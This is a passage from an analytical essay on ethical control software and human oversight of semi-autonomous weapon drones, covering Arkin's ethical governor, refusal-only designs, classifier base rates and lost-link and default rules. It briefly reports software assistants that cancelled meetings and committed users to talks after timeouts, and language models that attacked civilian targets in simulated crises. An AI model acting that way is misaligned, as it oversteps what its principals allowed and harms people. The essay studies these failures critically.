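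The control software proposes an attack, as the researchers set it to do for every identified enemy. The governor generates the relevant statements and checks its prohibitions. One prohibition, in logical form, is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". The software has identified the target, and the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so both parts are true. The governor suppresses the attack and passes on the reason for the human commander to see.

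In another scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The rules require an attack on the convoy. The governor rejects options that would damage either building and permits one that spares both, even though it might kill the people in the taxi. This is the correct result under the rules, which allow limited civilian harm for a target of that rating.

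The tests show that the software can draw the conclusions its rules contain. They provide little evidence that it could protect mourners in a real cemetery, because the simulation supplied the facts. The prohibition applies only if the system has data identifying the place as a landmark. If the cemetery is missing from the map, the software treats this condition as false, and this rule does not prevent the attack. The result is the same as if the system had confirmed that the place was not a landmark. A safer design would treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse to attack, at least for schools, hospitals and crowds.

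The prototype's cemetery rule is also simpler and stricter than the law it encodes. The law protects cultural property, which does not include every cemetery, and it does not generally forbid attacks on enemy soldiers near a monument. The stricter rule is reasonable, but a lawyer and a commander should make that choice rather than a programmer alone.

Nobody outside the Pentagon seems to know whether it ever meant to use the governor. When the technology writer Paul Hyman asked Arkin, he replied, "You have to ask them." He added that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in such projects.

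### Restricting the weapon after unexpected harm

The governor acts before an attack, while Arkin's "ethical adaptor" acts afterwards by taking weapons away from a robot whose attacks have done more harm than it predicted. The adaptor keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they stress that this is only a number and the robot feels nothing.

The adaptor compares the damage that actually occurred, d, with the damage the software had estimated, d̂. If the difference exceeds a threshold t, so that d − d̂ > t, it adds to the total according to the formula

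guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission, and a reduces the result for more important missions. In the published test, β was a weighted sum of four quantities:

| Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
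| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

An unmanned helicopter patrols two zones with three classes of weapon. It attacks an enemy unit with the most destructive class, having predicted no harm to civilians. Ground forces then report two civilian deaths, and the robot detects serious damage to a nearby building. The researchers count each of the two failures of prediction as one unit. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and θ plays no part in the example:

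0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

That exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapons, and the adaptor disables it. After a second attack kills more civilians than predicted, the total reaches the maximum of 100 and the adaptor disables the remaining weapons, though the robot can still carry out reconnaissance. The total cannot fall during the mission, but an operator can override the restriction.

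The adaptor responds to surprise more than to harm, though the principle is attractive because the weapon becomes less dangerous after a bad surprise without anyone having to admit a mistake. If an attack kills ten civilians exactly as predicted, the difference between d and d̂ is zero and the total doesn't change. The formula also counts military importance twice, first when the software works out how much harm was allowed and again when a shrinks the penalty for exceeding that amount. The same outcome would add 77 on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one. Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real use, but whoever replaces them will still have to explain why one casualty on their own side should ground the robot when two dead civilians do not.

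The adaptor also works only if somebody finds out what happened. In the test, troops near the target reported the dead. Our drone's operator may have no one on the ground to report deaths, and her video may have frozen before the strike. If the drone destroys itself in the attack, the adaptor has no weapon left to restrict. After an unexplained civilian death, a commander could apply the same idea to a whole unit by suspending every drone that runs the same software, pending an investigation.

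### Software that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think the governor attempts too much. They use the name "MaxAI" for designs like Arkin's, because these try to cover everything that is ethically permitted or required. Their alternative, "MinAI", covers only a few plainly forbidden things. People select the target through the normal military process, and the weapon then aborts if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as the Red Cross, a protected site or a signal of surrender. It never proposes an attack of its own. It keeps a log so that investigators can review each refusal.

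MinAI is meant to prevent accidents with ordinary guided weapons, such as a bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, or a missile that hits a Red Cross building. To prevent some of these, it would have to recognise a train or a red cross and have somewhere safe to send the weapon after aborting, but it would not have to assess the wider war.

Galliott and Scholz expect the objection that enemy fighters will paint red crosses on their vehicles. They reply that faking such protection is itself a violation of the law of war, and that surveillance could help expose it. MinAI also responds only to symbols not anticipated during targeting, so people who had already discovered the deception could take it into account. On tricks that fool image recognition, they cite two experiments with altered stop signs. The software misread every sign in one experiment, but in the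 other, a system that first had to find the sign in the scene, as a weapon would, read them all correctly. They call for more research, which seems wise because the experiments used road signs and MinAI would have to work on battlefields.

The case for refusal-only software is strong for a semi-autonomous weapon because the operator has already chosen the target, so the drone does not need to determine whether it should attack. Without its obligations, Arkin's governor would also be refusal-only software, with a longer list of rules. The two proposals would then differ mainly in whether that list should include proportionality.

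The short list protects far fewer people, though, because most civilians wear no symbol and do not live in protected buildings. It would cover the ambulance and perhaps the fighters with their hands up, but not the farmer whose pickup looks exactly like the mortar crew's. A display that showed "approved" whenever the software found no violation would therefore mislead the operator, since the result would mean only that the software had detected nothing on its list. She and her commander remain responsible for everything else, and the training should make that clear, because people who know that the software is checking may look less carefully themselves.

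### Whether moral judgment fits into rules

Many philosophers doubt that anyone could write down moral judgment as a set of rules. John Stuart Mill, who based morality on a single principle, still thought that rules of conduct always need exceptions. Others hold that no finite list could capture what a good person notices in a situation. If so, a programmer who encodes everything he can think of will still miss something a decent soldier would have seen. For example, a rule that protects people with raised hands does not protect a man who can't raise his because he is carrying a child. The objection also applies to moral theories built on rules, since somebody has to recognise which rule a situation falls under.

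Moor replies that people behave ethically without following an algorithm, so a machine could use whatever procedure they use. It would not need to be perfect, any more than a chess program needs to find the best possible move. The comparison is of limited help because a chess procedure can be judged by whether it wins games, and proportionality decisions have no similar measure of success. Designers could also train a neural network on human judgments instead of writing rules. Galliott and Scholz warn that such networks are hard to question, explain and supervise. The reviewer would also have no list of rules to read.

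MacIntosh (2017) argues that law and morality resemble automata in structure, and that we should automate the making and enforcement of law as far as possible because machines can lack human biases. Some of the law of war suits this treatment. For example, the rule against attacking a marked ambulance is close to an instruction that a machine could follow. A rule against causing excessive harm is much harder to automate, because deciding what counts as excessive requires the judgment that the programmer wanted to replace.

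Software that only refuses does not need a complete morality. This narrower reply seems better to me than either Moor's or MacIntosh's.

Software that blocks attacks but never authorizes them needs only rules whose exceptions can be ignored with little harm. For example, a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fires from it and ignores a warning. Software that disregards this exception will sometimes block a lawful attack, which is a military disadvantage but kills no patients. Software that grants permission to attack cannot safely ignore exceptions, because it may then kill someone it should have spared.

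### Lawful attacks that a soldier might not make

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objected in 2011 that a governor may enforce military rules rather than ethics. The prohibitions in Arkin's design come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which armed forces write for themselves. The governor will apply a commander's callous but lawful orders as reliably as humane ones.

Arkin and colleagues answer that the law of war already contains a good deal of compassion, since it protects civilians, the wounded and others who are not fighting. A weapon that obeyed it strictly would behave better than many soldiers have. States have also publicly agreed to the law, but not to any company's or programmer's private morality.

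The laws of war allow soldiers to spare a lawful target but do not require it. While fighting in Spain, George Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along holding up his trousers, but he chose not to because the man no longer seemed like an enemy. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons on grounds that hold even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. As an article from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI explains, the worry is that programmers might have a fully compliant weapon attack every lawful target it identifies, turning legal permission to attack into an instruction to do so.

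Arkin's fourth stage has this defect almost by design. A semi-autonomous drone with refusal-only software largely avoids it, because the operator can still let a lawful target go. She loses that freedom in the last 20 seconds, when the link is gone and she can no longer call off the attack. The same discretion that let Orwell hold his fire has also let other soldiers shoot prisoners. Refusal-only software can block some of the worst things a person might order without forcing her to attack anyone.

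### Acting for the right reasons

Many people would object to sending a soldier to war who feels nothing for other people, even if he followed every rule perfectly. They would also object to sending one who attacks only lawful targets but does so because he hates their ethnic group. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that killing requires the right reasons as well as the right target. A machine has no reasons of its own, so at best it resembles the unfeeling soldier.

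Moor answers that consciousness may not matter. A chess program plays well without awareness of the game, and a machine might reach good ethical decisions if it has the right information and processes it acceptably. That reply addresses whether the machine makes good decisions, but the objection concerns what it means to be killed by something that could not care. Even supporters of the objection usually regard it as one consideration among several. They accept that if a machine killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did, this could outweigh its lack of reasons. They would also find it hard to explain to villagers why an ordinary landmine is better than one that could recognise children and not detonate.

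The objection has much less force against software that refuses to attack, just as a rifle's safety catch doesn't need compassion. When the drone blocks an attack on an ambulance, the patients survive because designers and commanders had reasons to protect them. When the drone attacks the vehicle that the operator marked, the reasons for the attack are hers. The difficult case is the last 20 seconds, when the drone may continue towards a vehicle that she would have spared if she had seen the market. Her earlier reasons no longer fit the situation, and the drone cannot supply new ones.

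### When half the military labels are wrong

All of these designs rely on software that can identify what its sensors detect. Arkin and colleagues assume that this identification is accurate. They acknowledge that the technology of the time could not achieve this in most situations, but they expect machines eventually to surpass people at it. A high accuracy figure can also make a classifier seem much better than it is.

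Suppose that 1 vehicle in 20 on a road is military. The software correctly recognises 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly labels 5% of the civilian ones as military. Out of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 1,900 are civilian:

| | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road | 100 | 1,900 |
| Labelled "military" | 95 | 95 |

The software classifies 95% of military vehicles and 95% of civilian vehicles correctly, but civilian vehicles are so much more common that half of the vehicles it labels "military" are civilian.

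Recognising more of the military vehicles would barely help. If the software caught all 100, about 49% of its "military" labels would still be wrong. To make 95% of the labels correct, it would have to mislabel only about 1 civilian vehicle in 380, instead of 1 in 20. The road matters just as much as the software:

| Share of vehicles that are military | "Military" labels that are correct |
|---|---|
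| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |

A manufacturer who tests the software on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles can truthfully report that 95% of its "military" labels were correct. On the road in the example, only half of the software's "military" labels would be correct. If the governor's certainty measure λ comes from the manufacturer's test, it could pass a 95% threshold when the chance that the vehicle is military is only 50%. A reviewer therefore needs to know the mix of vehicles in the test, and the commander needs some idea of the mix where he plans to use the weapon.

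Even a correct label of "military" or "civilian" doesn't establish whether a vehicle is a lawful target. The law protects a military ambulance, for example, while a civilian pickup becomes a lawful target if it is carrying a mortar crew to its firing position.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that critics who focus on reliability misunderstand the rule of distinction and overlook how militaries develop and deploy these weapons. An ordinary bomb cannot recognise anything, so the people who aim it must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* also objects to treating reliability as a simple measure. The figures above support that objection, since 95% of a classifier's "military" labels can be correct on one road and only 16% on another. But they also show why the choice of road is part of the attack. Someone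 who sends such a weapon to a busy civilian road without asking how much of the traffic is military has not taken much care to distinguish.

The software's "military" label is more likely to be correct when a person chooses the target and the software only checks it. Suppose the operator has good intelligence and 90% of the vehicles she marks are military. If the same software also labels a vehicle "military", the chance that it is military rises to about 99%. If the software labels it "civilian", the chance falls to about 32%, which is reason enough to stop and look again. Both figures assume that her mistakes and the software's are unrelated, which is doubtful if they rely on the same camera.

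Refusal-only software also has a base-rate problem. Suppose operators mark 10,000 targets, of which 100 are protected by law, and the software again flags 95% of protected targets and 5% of lawful ones. It blocks 95 unlawful attacks and misses 5. It also blocks 495 lawful attacks, so about five out of six refusals are mistaken. Blocking those lawful attacks may be justified if it spares 95 ambulances or clinics. But operators who see that most refusals are wrong will start to distrust them, and may press for a way to switch the software off. Reducing false alarms could therefore protect more civilians than slightly improving the detection rate.

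### Measuring ethical performance

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called ASIMOV to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to handle it. Contractors develop simulations in which testers can vary a scenario and make it progressively harder. In the funeral scenario, for instance, a tester might add civilian mourners, remove the cemetery from the map or have one of the soldiers surrender.

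A scale of difficulty would help reviewers, because a score of 99% means little if nearly all the scenarios were easy. Reviewers would still need to look at individual failures, because software that passes 990 scenarios out of 1,000 is unacceptable if the other ten are the only ones in which somebody surrenders. A perfect score also does not prove that failures are very rare, since a system that fails once in every 100 scenarios still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row.

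Moor thought the most serious obstacle to ethical machines was their lack of common sense. Language models, the software behind chatbots, have absorbed a lot of everyday knowledge from text, and researchers have begun to test how they handle the law of war. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models requests that explicitly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused, although some of the more complicated requests, which used technical language or asked for computer code, exposed weaknesses. With a standard safety instruction, most of the models explained their refusals better.

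Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested language models in a role closer to command. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets as the conflict developed in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, and tolerated more civilian harm in later turns than in earlier ones.

The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, refusing an openly unlawful request is probably easier than noticing, in the middle of a campaign, that the most useful target is civilian. A weapon's software would have to do the harder task, because an operator who marks an ambulance by mistake does not describe it as an ambulance. Both experiments also gave the models written descriptions, so neither tested whether a model could recognise a vehicle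 through a drone's camera. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so a reviewer would need results for the exact version in the weapon, and new results after every update.

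## Setting when control passes between human and machine

If the drone's software detects people beside a marked vehicle and cannot tell whether they are fighters, it can refuse to attack or ask the operator. Asking helps when she can see or understand something the software has missed. But asking takes time, the vehicle keeps moving, and she may not answer. Before the mission, somebody therefore has to decide when the drone should hand a decision to the operator and what it should do if she doesn't make one.

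### Five questions about a transfer

A reviewer can pin down any transfer of control, whether from person to machine or back again, by asking five questions about it. The drone needs at least two transfers, one when the operator hands it the approach to the target and one when it hands back a decision about people nearby:

| Question | Operator hands over the approach | Drone hands back a decision |
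|---|---|---|
| Who may start it? | The operator | The drone's software |
| On what condition? | She has marked a vehicle within the commander's limits | People appear within a set distance of the vehicle |
| Who must accept it? | The drone confirms that it is tracking the marked vehicle | The operator acknowledges the request |
| How long may it take? | A few seconds, while the vehicle is in view | Until the last moment at which the drone can break off |
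| What happens if no one answers? | The approach does not begin | The default action |

Designers can easily forget that the operator has to accept a transfer of control. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, a study of software assistants, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011, first published in 2002) point out that a program that hands someone a decision by email may not know whether she has read the email. The design should treat a decision as still with the drone until its operator acknowledges the request. Otherwise, the software may stop checking several seconds before the operator knows she is in charge.

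Engineers also distinguish between shared, traded and supervisory control. Under shared control, the person and the machine work on the same task at the same time, as when the operator points the camera and the software steadies it. Under traded control, they take turns. For example, she might steer the drone until she marks the vehicle, then leave the flying to the software. Under supervisory control, she sets the task, watches the machine carry it out and steps in if something goes wrong.

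One attack can involve traded, shared and supervisory control. Traded control leaves the clearest record, because a log can show who had authority at each second. With shared control, investigators may struggle to separate the operator's contribution from the software's. Under supervisory control, the supervisor is formally in charge throughout, even if she has little influence on what happens.

### Approval and veto

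Approval and veto systems, levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, differ mainly in what they do if the operator does not respond (the last question in the table). An approval system holds fire, while a veto system attacks.

Approval and veto systems also leave different evidence. An approval has a name and a time attached. If an attack went ahead because nobody vetoed it, the log may contain nothing, and an investigator could not tell whether the operator agreed, was looking at another screen or never received the request. A veto system should at least record that the request reached the operator and what was on her display at the time.

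*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses two military arrangements. With "clear to fire", people identify the target before the unmanned vehicle arrives, and the vehicle receives permission to fire once it is on the scene. With "command by negation", a human overseer monitors the vehicle's targeting and can override it.

An approval can also go out of date. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds, so an attack that the operator approved when the vehicle was on an empty road may take place outside a school. Arkin and colleagues want their software to recheck the conditions for using force during the mission, instead of relying on permission given on arrival. An expiry time on the approval would serve the same purpose more simply.

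Our drone uses both arrangements. The operator approves the attack by marking the vehicle, and after that she can only veto it. A manufacturer who says that "a human approves every strike" is describing only the start of the attack, so a reviewer should ask how long the operator's approval lasts and what she can do after giving it.

### When software should ask and how long it should wait

Scerri and colleagues developed their account of transfer of control after a simpler method failed in their office. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using software assistants called Fridays to reschedule meetings, order lunch and find speakers. An assistant often couldn't tell whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but would have found it a nuisance to be asked constantly.

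The early version learned from each user's past choices when to act and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it kept waiting while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the software decided for itself. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, and a third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

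Part of the trouble was that the same time limit affected desk and handheld users differently. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, as the researchers assume in their model, a five-minute limit expires before the user answers in 37% of cases at a desk and 92% of cases on the handheld.

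The researchers replaced the single handover with a strategy, a planned sequence of control transfers and actions that postpone the deadline. They write H for giving control to the human, A for the software deciding by itself, and D for postponing the deadline, for example by moving the meeting back. Under H(5)A, the software asks the human, waits five minutes, then decides. Under HDA, it asks, postpones the deadline if no answer comes, and decides only if there is still no answer.

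The expected value of a strategy that does not buy time is

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision arriving at time t, EQ(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever is in control then, and W(t) is the cost of having waited that long. The integral adds up the value of a decision at every possible moment, weighted by how likely it is to come then. If the software asks a human and takes the decision back at time T, the formula becomes

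EU(HA) = ∫₀^T P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [EQ_A(T) − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt

The first part covers the cases in which the human replies in time. The last integral is the probability that she doesn't, and it multiplies the value of the software's own decision. An action that gains time adds a fixed penalty but reduces the penalty for waiting afterwards.

No strategy is best in every situation. The software should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's better judgment. But if that harm grows at a steady rate and a reply is as likely in the next minute as in the last, the software should leave the decision with the human indefinitely. In the researchers' main example, gaining extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because someone who almost never answers won't use it and someone who answers quickly doesn't need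 it.

The revised assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the software usually made at least half of those changes itself. These results are good evidence that the method works for an office diary, where colleagues can rebook a meeting the software wrongly cancelled.

### What the formula leaves out when the decision is to kill

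The formula puts all gains and losses on one scale, so a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. This suits the principle of proportionality better than the principle of distinction, which forbids a commander to target civilians, however useful their deaths would be. The formula also measures benefit to the "team", which does not include civilians. Their deaths count only if a designer includes them, and the designer decides how much weight they get.

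The formula also leaves out responsibility. Who decides matters only through its effect on the quality and timing of the decision. If tests showed that the software judged targets slightly better than the operator, the formula would give no reason ever to ask her. Someone who thinks a person must make decisions about killing, or that someone must be answerable for them, would have to add that as a separate requirement.

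Two of the researchers' assumptions also suit meetings better than attacks. The first is that a longer wait is never less harmful than a shorter one. When a supply truck is standing next to a school bus, waiting two minutes can save lives, so a designer would have to count that benefit elsewhere, for example in the quality of a later decision. The second is that users are right, since the deployed assistants treated any reply from a user as correct. A researcher knows whether she is coming to a meeting, but an operator who has had four seconds to look at shapes beside a pickup may be wrong.

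Some users wanted guarantees, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions outright, which partly meets these objections. A user could forbid the software to move meetings to lunchtime, for example, and no gain in convenience would then justify an exception. A weapon's designer could treat the legal prohibitions in the same way and use the formula only to choose among the remaining actions.

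If a user has forbidden every action available in some situation, the software must also avoid any earlier step that might lead there. Likewise, a commander who would accept neither an unsupervised attack near a crowd nor a drone breaking off above it should not send the drone to a place where it may have to do one or the other.

### Twenty seconds and no reply

Now suppose the link holds. Twenty seconds before impact, the drone's software detects people near the vehicle and prompts the operator to decide whether to continue. If reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of m seconds, the share of prompts still unanswered after T seconds is e^(−T/m), which is the last integral in the formula above.

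If an operator's response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, the probability of no response within 20 seconds is e^(−2), or 13.5%. With a mean of 40 seconds, it is e^(−0.5), or 61%. When the operator doesn't respond in time, the default action determines whether the attack goes ahead, so whoever set the default has made the decision. With the 40-second mean, that person decides more of these attacks than the operator does.

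If the drone can't break off in the last five of the 20 seconds, she has only 15 seconds to reply, and the unanswered shares rise to 22% and 69%. With the full 20 seconds, her mean reply time would have to be less than about 6.7 seconds for the unanswered share to fall below 5%.

An operator may also reply without making a considered decision. In the exponential model with a mean of 10 seconds, 18% of replies arrive within two seconds, which is hardly enough time to look at the picture. Real reply times will be distributed differently, and designers need to measure them with trained operators under realistic conditions before setting a time limit.

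### Abort, wait or proceed

Imagine 1,000 such requests, and suppose that the operator would have stopped the attack in a fifth of them if she had answered. Suppose also that she is equally likely to miss either kind of request. The table shows the consequences of the two simplest defaults:

| Mean reply time | Requests unanswered | Under "proceed", attacks she would have stopped | Under "abort", attacks she would have allowed |
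|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 135 | 27 go ahead | 108 do not happen |
| 40 seconds | 607 | 121 go ahead | 486 do not happen |

Slower replies increase both kinds of error, but the ratio stays at one to four. Choosing "proceed" therefore means accepting one attack that the operator would have stopped for every four she would have allowed. The ratio is probably worse in practice, because difficult cases take longer to judge and so are more likely to go unanswered.

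Abort is the better default for the drone. The operator may find the vehicle again after a mistaken abort, but she can't undo the deaths from a mistaken attack. The drone prompted her because something had changed since she marked the target, so her earlier approval is weak evidence that she would want it to continue. The opposite default may suit a ship's last-resort gun.

Waiting is sometimes a very good compromise. If the drone can break off and circle for another minute, a slow operator with a mean reply time of 40 seconds has 80 seconds in all, and the share of requests left unanswered falls from 61% to 13.5%. But the scene will have changed again by then, so she also needs an updated picture. Waiting also only postpones the choice of a default, because the drone must eventually attack or leave. The assistant that put off a meeting almost 50 times shows why delays need a limit, and the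 researchers' later version effectively forbade a fourth postponement.

A design could also send the request to two people at once. If their reply times were independent and each averaged 10 seconds, both would fail to answer within 20 seconds only 1.8% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because a jammed link or confusing picture could delay them both, and each might leave the answer to the other. If the two people disagree, an order to stop should prevail.

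Someone also needs to be responsible for the default. A manufacturer may have chosen it years before the mission, perhaps because a weapon that rarely breaks off an attack does better in trials. The commander should have to confirm the default for each mission, and the operator should be able to see it on her display, because it determines whether an attack goes ahead if she does not respond.

### Overriding a refusal

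Sometimes the operator will want the drone to do something its software has refused. Arkin's ethical governor is paired with a responsibility advisor, which manages such overrides and records who accepted responsibility for the mission.

In the prototype that Arkin and colleagues describe, the advisor starts before launch by checking the operator's identity, her authority to run the mission, and the date of her last training. She chooses a mission that a superior has approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force individually. The advisor also shows her any prohibition that has changed since her training, along with related cases from the news. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

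During the mission, an override reverses the governor's setting:

| Governor | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No | The weapon does not fire |
| Refuses | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Permits | No | The weapon fires |
| Permits | Yes | The weapon does not fire |

The operator has to do much more to allow force than to stop it. If the governor has refused to permit an attack, the advisor lists every prohibition that the attack seems to break and explains each one, including the text of the law if she asks. She must acknowledge each violation separately. A second person, ideally her immediate superior, must also authorise the override with a separate code. The system then automatically notifies higher authorities, and Arkin and colleagues also want the record to reach military lawyers and international authorities.

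Stopping an attack takes one person and no prior explanation. Arkin described this control to Hyman as "like a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". It makes sense for stopping an attack to be easier than overriding a refusal to fire, because a mistaken stop usually loses a military opportunity, while a mistaken override may kill people whom the law protects. The button should always mean "do not fire". If it reversed the current setting, an operator who pressed it just as the governor changed from permission to refusal would be telling the weapon to fire.

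Arkin and colleagues doubt whether a design should let anyone override a refusal, and say it may be wise to leave the option out. Their case for keeping it draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought leaders might break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and would have to bear the guilt. Walzer's argument is a moral one about extreme emergencies. The law has no general exception for them, and an operator chasing one pickup is far from facing one.

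An operator may want to override the software simply because it has made a factual mistake, such as classifying a truck as an ambulance because of red paint on the door. Correcting that error does not break the law, while attacking a real ambulance does, but her screen would show both as violations of the same prohibition. A better design would let two people together correct a fact, with the evidence on record, but let nobody suspend the prohibition. It should also require a second person when an operator takes direct control of the weapon, where Arkin and colleagues suggest only a warning and a second pull of the trigger.

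If each prohibition took four seconds, five would use up the drone's last 20 seconds before her superior had seen the request. The refusal would then stand, which is probably the right result when time is short.

An acknowledgement shows that the operator saw a warning, which makes it hard for her to plead ignorance later, but not that she understood the warning or had a real chance to act on it. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into software, so her acknowledgement should not relieve them of blame. Arkin's team tested the advisor in only two scenarios, with an experimenter posing as a new user. The software displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions, but the team had not yet found out whether people who used the advisor obeyed the law better than people who didn't.

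### The rule for a lost link

When the link fails, control passes to the drone without anyone choosing to hand it over. The designer has to decide how long an interruption must last to count as a failure. If the drone treats every half-second interruption as a lost link, it will keep breaking off needlessly. If it waits ten seconds, half of the last 20 seconds will have gone. The designer must also decide whether control returns to the operator automatically when the signal does, since she may need a moment to understand a scene she last saw 15 seconds earlier.

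American policy once limited what semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms could do "in the event of degraded or lost communications". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that such a weapon would not select and attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

The rule only prevented the drone from looking for a new target by itself. If the operator had marked the vehicle before the link failed, the drone could continue its attack, even into a market.

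The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required that a semi-autonomous drone not attack targets nobody had selected if it lost its communications link. The 2023 edition omits that sentence but keeps much of its effect. A weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing the link has an autonomous mode, so it would normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Neither edition banned such a weapon completely, since the 2012 edition also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside its rules. But the old sentence was useful to testers, who could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything that nobody had selected. Reviewers now have to infer this requirement from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and the list of exemptions from senior approval.

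Another rule became stricter. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that could not complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended had to stop or "seek" more input from the operator. The 2023 text adds limits on area and other conditions, and requires the weapon to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A drone with a broken link can no longer meet the rule just by seeking input, so it must break off the attack if the marked vehicle leaves the area that the commander set.

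The later text protects the market only if the commander drew the area to exclude it. It also lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But this requirement explicitly does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". A designer could defend either continuing or aborting under that wording.

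If the drone loses its link to the operator, the best rule would let it continue the attack only while it is still tracking the marked vehicle within the commander's limits on area and time, and has detected no people whom the operator has not considered. Otherwise the drone should break off the attack. The software might still fail to detect someone, so the commander should not rely on this rule where he expects crowds.

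The policy may change again under the presidential memorandum of June 2026. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, the American senator Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the human judgment that commanders and operators can exercise. According to Just Security, the revision is an opportunity to tighten the directive's definitions. It could also restore the sentence about lost communications and specify what a weapon should do about a target that someone has already selected.

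### Decisions made in advance

Someone chooses each of these defaults before the situation arises. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes making such decisions formally and deliberately through an "advance control directive", in which authorised people would decide what an autonomous system may do when nobody can supervise it closely. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide for herself.

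Devitt considers systems that act too fast for a person to follow, systems that act too slowly for anyone to stay attentive, and systems that operate in numbers too large for one person to watch. In each case, the people who will be responsible for the system would first work with it in simulations, exercises and trials. Simulations could slow a fast system enough for them to examine each decision, or compress weeks of a slow system's operation into an afternoon. With expert advice and no time pressure, these people would then choose which actions to permit and record them in an explicit agreement that investigators could consult after an incident.

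This has a clear advantage over a default that an engineer chose without telling anyone, because someone with authority has thought about the choice, with far more than 20 seconds to do so, and signed it. Devitt's proposal concerns autonomous weapons, but the same kind of document could specify what our semi-autonomous drone does when its link fails.

The main objection is that people who consent in advance can't foresee the case that eventually arises. A directive with only 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the vehicle has left the road or whether people are nearby, would have to cover more than a million combinations. The people writing it could not examine them all, and the next mission might depend on a condition they had left out. Devitt accepts that a person is to blame only if she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. People who sign a statement accepting moral responsibility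 are therefore still not responsible for a death they could not reasonably have foreseen. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for such directives.

The comparison with medicine is also weak because the patient accepts a risk to herself, while the commander accepts one on behalf of people who have not agreed to it. The patient also usually has a doctor or relative at the bedside who can notice that her instructions do not fit her condition, whereas nobody is with the drone to notice a similar mismatch.

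Advance directives are still useful despite these objections, because people can foresee types of events without foreseeing each one. Any commander can predict that vehicles sometimes turn off roads, even though none could have predicted that this driver would turn into this market at 10:42. The commander's directive could require the drone to break off if the vehicle turns, or in any situation the directive does not cover. If she had authorised it to continue in all circumstances, she could hardly claim afterwards that the turn was unforeseeable.

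A directive that only restricts the weapon is much safer than one that authorises new attacks, just as software is safer when it can only block attacks. A directive should also expire, since a judgment made when a road was empty may not hold an hour later, when a market has opened there.

### Command instead of control

Meaningful human control is the usual name for the demand that people keep enough control over weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call it a "limiting concept" because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They argue that as machines become more capable, the human role shifts from control to command, and that the standard should shift with it.

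Hepworth and colleagues use mission command as their model. Many Western armed forces use it with human subordinates. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and describes the desired result, then leaves subordinates to choose the method. Under the Australian doctrine they draw on, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while "control" has the narrower meaning of authority over part of the activities of other units. Devitt likewise argues that command can preserve responsibility without constant direct control.

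The word does describe the commander's part in the drone attack well, since he never touches the controls. A standard that covered only the operator's screen would omit some of the most important human decisions, such as whether to launch.

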